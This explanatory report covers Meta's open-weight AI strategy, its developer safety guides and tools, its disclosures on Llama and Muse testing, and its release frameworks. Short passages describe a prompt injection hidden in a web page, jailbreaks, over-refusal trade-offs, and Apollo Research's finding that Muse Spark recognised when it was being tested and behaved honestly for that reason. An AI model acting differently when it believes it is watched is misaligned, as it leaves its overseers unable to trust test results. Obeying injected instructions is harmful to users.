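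This led him to emphasize almost the opposite of his 2025 letter. He granted that releasing capable models carries risks, but thought the greatest danger was labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", since nobody else would have a system able to check theirs.

The argument is most convincing for computer security, where defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and repair weaknesses. As an example, Zuckerberg wrote that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities in a recent security incident. But defenders still have to apply the repair before somebody exploits the weakness.

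Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg, because a second superintelligent biologist doesn't offset the first the way a second lawyer might. He argued instead that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. He wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but with open weights, an adjustment would help only with future models.

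A balance of power also doesn't strictly require open weights. Much of the essay is about personal agents, AI assistants that Meta would offer to billions of people free or at low cost. Meta could distribute these agents widely and still decide how they work and who may use them.

Zuckerberg also returned to the national argument. He wanted American open models to become the best in the world, but opposed restricting access to foreign ones. He complained that American labs face tighter limits on training data, and defended distillation (training one model on another's output) by saying that "you can learn from anything you can observe". OpenAI and Anthropic were then lobbying the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

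He also wrote that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had played down what Meta would lose by releasing any one model openly. If a short lead is that valuable, Meta has a good commercial reason to delay releasing its weights.

### Reactions to Muse Glimmer and the essay

Along with the essay, Meta released the small Muse Glimmer model and promised the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* quotes an announcement that Meta was "open sourcing the model weights" of Glimmer. According to Verdict, a practical reason for the release was that most AI products still depend on a network connection and somebody else's servers, while Glimmer runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip.

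In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) was pleased to see Meta "back in the open weights game" and preferred the new license to the "janky" ones for Llama. Others suspected that Meta had fallen behind and was changing tactics. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support.

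The strongest criticism came from Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable", and called for governments to pause advanced AI development.

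Aguirre's objection applies to closed labs too, but it is central to Zuckerberg's theory because billions of agents can balance one another on people's behalf only if each agent does what its owner wants. Zuckerberg's answer was that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so widespread use would show that the problem had been solved. Widespread use is weak evidence of that, since people can trust a system that later fails them.

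Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are valuable. But he thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models, and he hoped for "as much competition as possible".

### Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder

Meta released the larger model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It now used the term "open-weight" and emphasized the freedom to run an advanced model at home, which requires two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta still held that open releases help safety research across the field, but it also acknowledged that open weights raise considerations of their own, and it gave this version extra safety training before release.

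In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Excluding it and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one. That supports Zuckerberg's complaint that the United States was losing this contest, and is at odds with Clegg's hope in 2024 that American models would set the standard.

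Lambert's main reservation was the license, which requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. He also found it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on Muse Spark Open's output, a practice Zuckerberg had defended two months earlier.

Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with the added safety training. When Meta released it, Muse Spark 1.3 was already out, and three days earlier Meta had introduced the stronger Muse Wonder without releasing its weights. In its post on Muse Spark Open, Meta doesn't explain why one model is open and the other closed. Zuckerberg had described the danger of a company keeping a model entirely for itself, but Meta isn't doing that with Muse Wonder, since customers can pay to use it.

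## What do the safety documents promise, and can the claims be checked?

Meta tells developers that it tested the model before release, and it offers them advice and free tools for making their own products safe. It has never promised that every product built on Llama will be safe. Outsiders can download and try both the model and the tools. But they can judge Meta's own tests only where it published the methods and results, and it published far more for Llama 2 and Llama 3 than for Llama 4.

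### How the use guide changed

In the first Responsible Use Guide, from July 2023, Meta divides the work of building a product into four stages. The developer chooses a use, fine-tunes the model for it, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and gives users a way to report bad answers. The developer is responsible for assessing the risks of that use. For instance, a company building a homework helper for children has to decide which subjects are off limits, because Meta doesn't know who the users will be.

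Much of the advice is about where in the process to put safeguards. In the July 2024 edition, Meta warns that removing all unsafe material from the training data can backfire, because the model may then fail to recognize such material later. A list of banned phrases is easy to write, but it can block medical questions that contain sexual terms. Meta considers a classifier, a model trained to sort text by its meaning, more effective but harder to build.

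In April 2024, Meta added a passage on the trade-off between refusing and helping. Suppose a developer forbids help with scams and a user asks, "How does a ponzi scheme operate?" The model can refuse, which follows the policy most strictly, or explain in detail, which is more useful to a curious or worried person. A stricter model is more likely to turn away someone who asks how to avoid identity theft. Meta thinks it is "probably impossible" to escape this trade-off and leaves the balance to the developer. It doesn't suggest how many wrongly refused questions would be acceptable for each scam stopped.

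Meta also renamed the two middle stages in that edition. Fine-tuning became "model-level alignment" and filtering became "system-level alignment", where alignment means getting the product to follow the developer's policies. Meta now described Llama as one part of a larger system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". It recommended adding its separate filter, Llama Guard 2, for better safety.

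The July 2024 edition adds advice on connecting Llama to other software, using it in several languages and having it write code, and recommends separate safeguards for each. Meta warns that the protections a developer trains into a model won't work perfectly and "may be subverted". The September edition, for Llama 3.2, adds a section on images but otherwise changes little, and its table of contents still lists "Llama 3.1 model overview".

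According to its web page, the Llama 4 edition, now called the *Developer Use Guide*, adds advice on reasoning and on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. A more practical companion page, Meta's *Developer use guide resources*, lists 13 kinds of harm that a developer can use as a first draft of a content policy, and suggests having two or three people review each training example. The page was out of date in May 2026, when it still recommended Llama Guard 3 a year after Meta had released Llama Guard 4.

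### What the separate tools do

A customer-service chatbot that reads web pages and writes code could use all three of Meta's main safety tools. One of them, Llama Guard, filters messages and replies. Its newest version, released on 29 April 2025, is a cut-down form of Llama 4 Scout, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025). It checks text and images for 14 categories of harm, including false information about how to vote, and developers can also write their own categories.

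Prompt Guard detects two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in other material, such as a web page with a line telling the chatbot to reveal a customer's address. Meta trained Prompt Guard on a large collection of known attacks, so a new kind of attack may get past it.

Code Shield looks for known security weaknesses in the code that Llama writes, so that the developer can block insecure code before anyone uses it. It doesn't detect whether the person asking for the code has bad intentions. For that, Meta recommends Llama Guard, which can help stop Llama from answering requests for help with cyberattacks.

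Meta includes these tools by default in its demonstration apps, but developers who download only the weights have to add them. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Llama 4 together with Llama Guard 3, according to the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Those tests don't show how Llama 4 behaves without the filter.

### The tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3

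In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta described giving the chat models about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and Meta counted the two lowest ratings as violations. Llama 2's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models tested, including ChatGPT. Meta cautioned that the ratings were subjective and that its content standards probably favored its own models.

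Such ratings measure how often a model produces objectionable text, but not whether the text would help anyone do harm. For Llama 3.1, Meta therefore ran two "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. It published both in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 family.

The first study tested whether Llama 3.1 405B helps people hack. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experts and half novices. Each volunteer attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama. Neither group did significantly better with Llama. This is somewhat more reassuring because practice alone should have helped the volunteers on their second attempt. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

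The second study tested whether Llama 3.1 helps people plan chemical and biological attacks. Pairs of participants, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a fictitious plan. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had the model, connected to web search and a library of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy and likelihood of success, and Meta found no significant benefit from using the model.

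Meta wrote that it had checked that its sample was large enough, but it didn't give the number of participants. The study also covered only planning, so it couldn't measure whether Llama would help someone struggling in a laboratory. Still, critics can examine and dispute the study's design, which is much harder with Meta's tests of Llama 4.

### What Meta published for Llama 4

The Llama 4 model card names weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as three "critical risks". For chemical and biological weapons, Meta says it used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors". The card doesn't describe the tests or report their results.

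On child safety, Meta reports that it filtered the training data, had experts assess the trained model and extended its tests to multiple images and languages. It gives no results for these steps either.

For cyberattacks, Meta identified the abilities an attacker would need and used challenges to test Llama 4 and "peer models" for them. It gives no scores and doesn't name the other models. In the version of the card quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta concludes that Llama 4 does not "introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but that sentence is missing from Microsoft's copy.

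Meta's model card gives Maverick's scores to a decimal place on tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and chart reading.

The release post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, describes an automated tester Meta developed called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing), which imitates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation. This let Meta's human testers concentrate on newer kinds of attack. Meta doesn't report how often GOAT or the human testers succeeded.

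The only figures in the safety part of the post concern politics. Llama 4 refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also found that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Meta didn't publish the questions with the post.

Fewer refusals may well make Llama 4 more useful. Meta worked on this deliberately, and the model card includes sample instructions for developers under which Llama 4 need not "be respectful when the user prompts you to say something rude". But by the guide's reasoning, a model that refuses less is likely to answer more harmful requests. Meta reported the improvement in refusals without the rate of harmful answers, so readers can't tell whether that rate rose.

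Meta released Llama 4 without a research paper and seems not to have published one since. In April 2026, a year after the release, Meta's Developer Use Guide page still directed readers to the Llama 3 paper for details of safety testing. Readers can't use that paper to answer questions about Llama 4, which has a different design and was trained on images as well as text.

### The leaderboard score

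Meta also wrote in the release post that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The version that developers could download was different.

LMArena responded that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters, and LMArena changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions and that developers could now adapt the one it had released. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Critics also alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta denied training on test sets.

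The sentence in the release post was accurate because it included the word "experimental", but many readers would have assumed the score was for the model they were about to download. A smaller mismatch concerns images. In the post, Meta reports good results with up to eight images at a time. In the model card, which is the better guide for a company deciding what to build, Meta says it tested Llama 4 with up to five and tells developers to do their own testing beyond that.

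Outsiders could expose the leaderboard problem because Meta had published a score and released a model to compare it with. They can't check the weapons tests the same way because, although they have the model, Meta hasn't published numerical results for those tests.

### Criticism of the guide and the disclosures

*Responsible Use*, an article from the Washington think tank New America, criticized the Llama 2 guide for placing "a huge amount of trust" in developers. The article said that even well-meaning developers might struggle to follow the guide because it was "frustratingly inspecific", and suggested adding hypothetical cases. The Ponzi example in the next year's edition is a small step in that direction, but it illustrates a dilemma without showing developers how to reach a decision.

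Meta answers the complaint about trust by arguing that developers know their own products best. In *Responsible AI*, Meta argues that control over the safeguards lets developers make their products safer, and says it followed the guide's main steps when building its own assistant, Meta AI. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Meta (2023) cited the guide and the Llama 2 paper as signs of a "thoughtful and careful approach". It also called responsible AI work "iterative", meaning that methods improve as new problems appear.

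This is a fair defense of giving advice to honest companies, but it doesn't help with dishonest ones, because people who have a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards.

In its Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Meta received 54 in October 2023 and 60 in May 2024, both for Llama 2, but only 31 for Llama 4 in December 2025. Stanford had revised its criteria by then, so the drop isn't an exact measure of how Meta's behavior changed.

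Nine of the questions cover risks and the measures a company takes against them. Meta earned one point out of nine, for naming the risks it had considered. It earned none for reporting results, naming outside evaluators or showing that its safety training worked. A company could earn a point for results by publishing the share of attacks that succeeded in each area of risk, and one for safety training by publishing those figures from before and after the training.

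Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for Llama Guard in this group of questions because the filter is a separate model rather than a change to Llama itself. That seems harsh, given how much of Meta's approach to safety depends on separate tools. Even with that credit, Meta would have scored low because it still hadn't published results for Llama 4 itself.

Another possible defense is that anyone can test an open-weight model. On the index's question about how fast Llama 4 runs, the answer given for Meta is that "any developer can benchmark inference", and Stanford CRFM awarded no point. Outside tests are valuable, and developers can't run them as freely on a closed model. But these tests begin after release, when Meta can no longer recall the weights, and they can't show what Meta knew when it decided to release the model.

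### Meta's rules for releasing a model

Meta earned a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would hold a model back. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sets out risk levels for catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the disasters the framework describes. If the model would help substantially but not be enough by itself, Meta would not release it. Meta could release a model of moderate risk with suitable protections.

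Before a release, Meta's staff assess the risk that remains after all safeguards. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more protections. Stanford CRFM noted that Meta describes this process without disclosing the results, so outsiders can't check how Meta applied it to Llama 4. Meta called the framework a first version and expected to revise it.

Meta updated its safety framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released the closed model Muse Spark. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds a third danger, loss of control, which means an AI system acting in ways that people can't stop or correct. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "more rigorous".

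### More evidence for Muse

Along with the new framework, Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which describes its tests of the model in more than 150 pages. The report presents the evidence behind the decision to launch, compares Muse Spark with Meta's risk thresholds and with similar models, and explains who made the decision. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* does much the same for the next version and also covers how Meta protects the weights from theft.

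Some of the evidence came from outside Meta. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a test with 5,874 scenarios that put a model under pressure, such as a shortage of resources, and let it use a dangerous tool to finish its task. Meta's Muse Spark was less likely to use the dangerous tool than other leading models.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, examined a nearly finished version of Muse Spark and found that it had the highest rate of recognizing that it was being tested of any model Apollo had seen. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Good test results from such a model are weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Meta's documents on Llama 4 contain nothing as specific or as unflattering.

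Meta released the weights of Llama 4 with little evidence about its safety. For Muse Spark, it published a long report but not the weights. In October 2026, it set out to provide both for Muse Spark Open. Meta said the model had met the release thresholds of its framework, by then called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It said detailed results were in the model card and a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

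Detailed results alone would improve on Llama 4's card, because researchers could download the model, repeat the tests and compare the numbers. To do that properly, they would also need the test questions and scoring rules. Meta also released the weights before the full report, so anyone who found a serious mistake in the report could warn developers but couldn't prevent the release.
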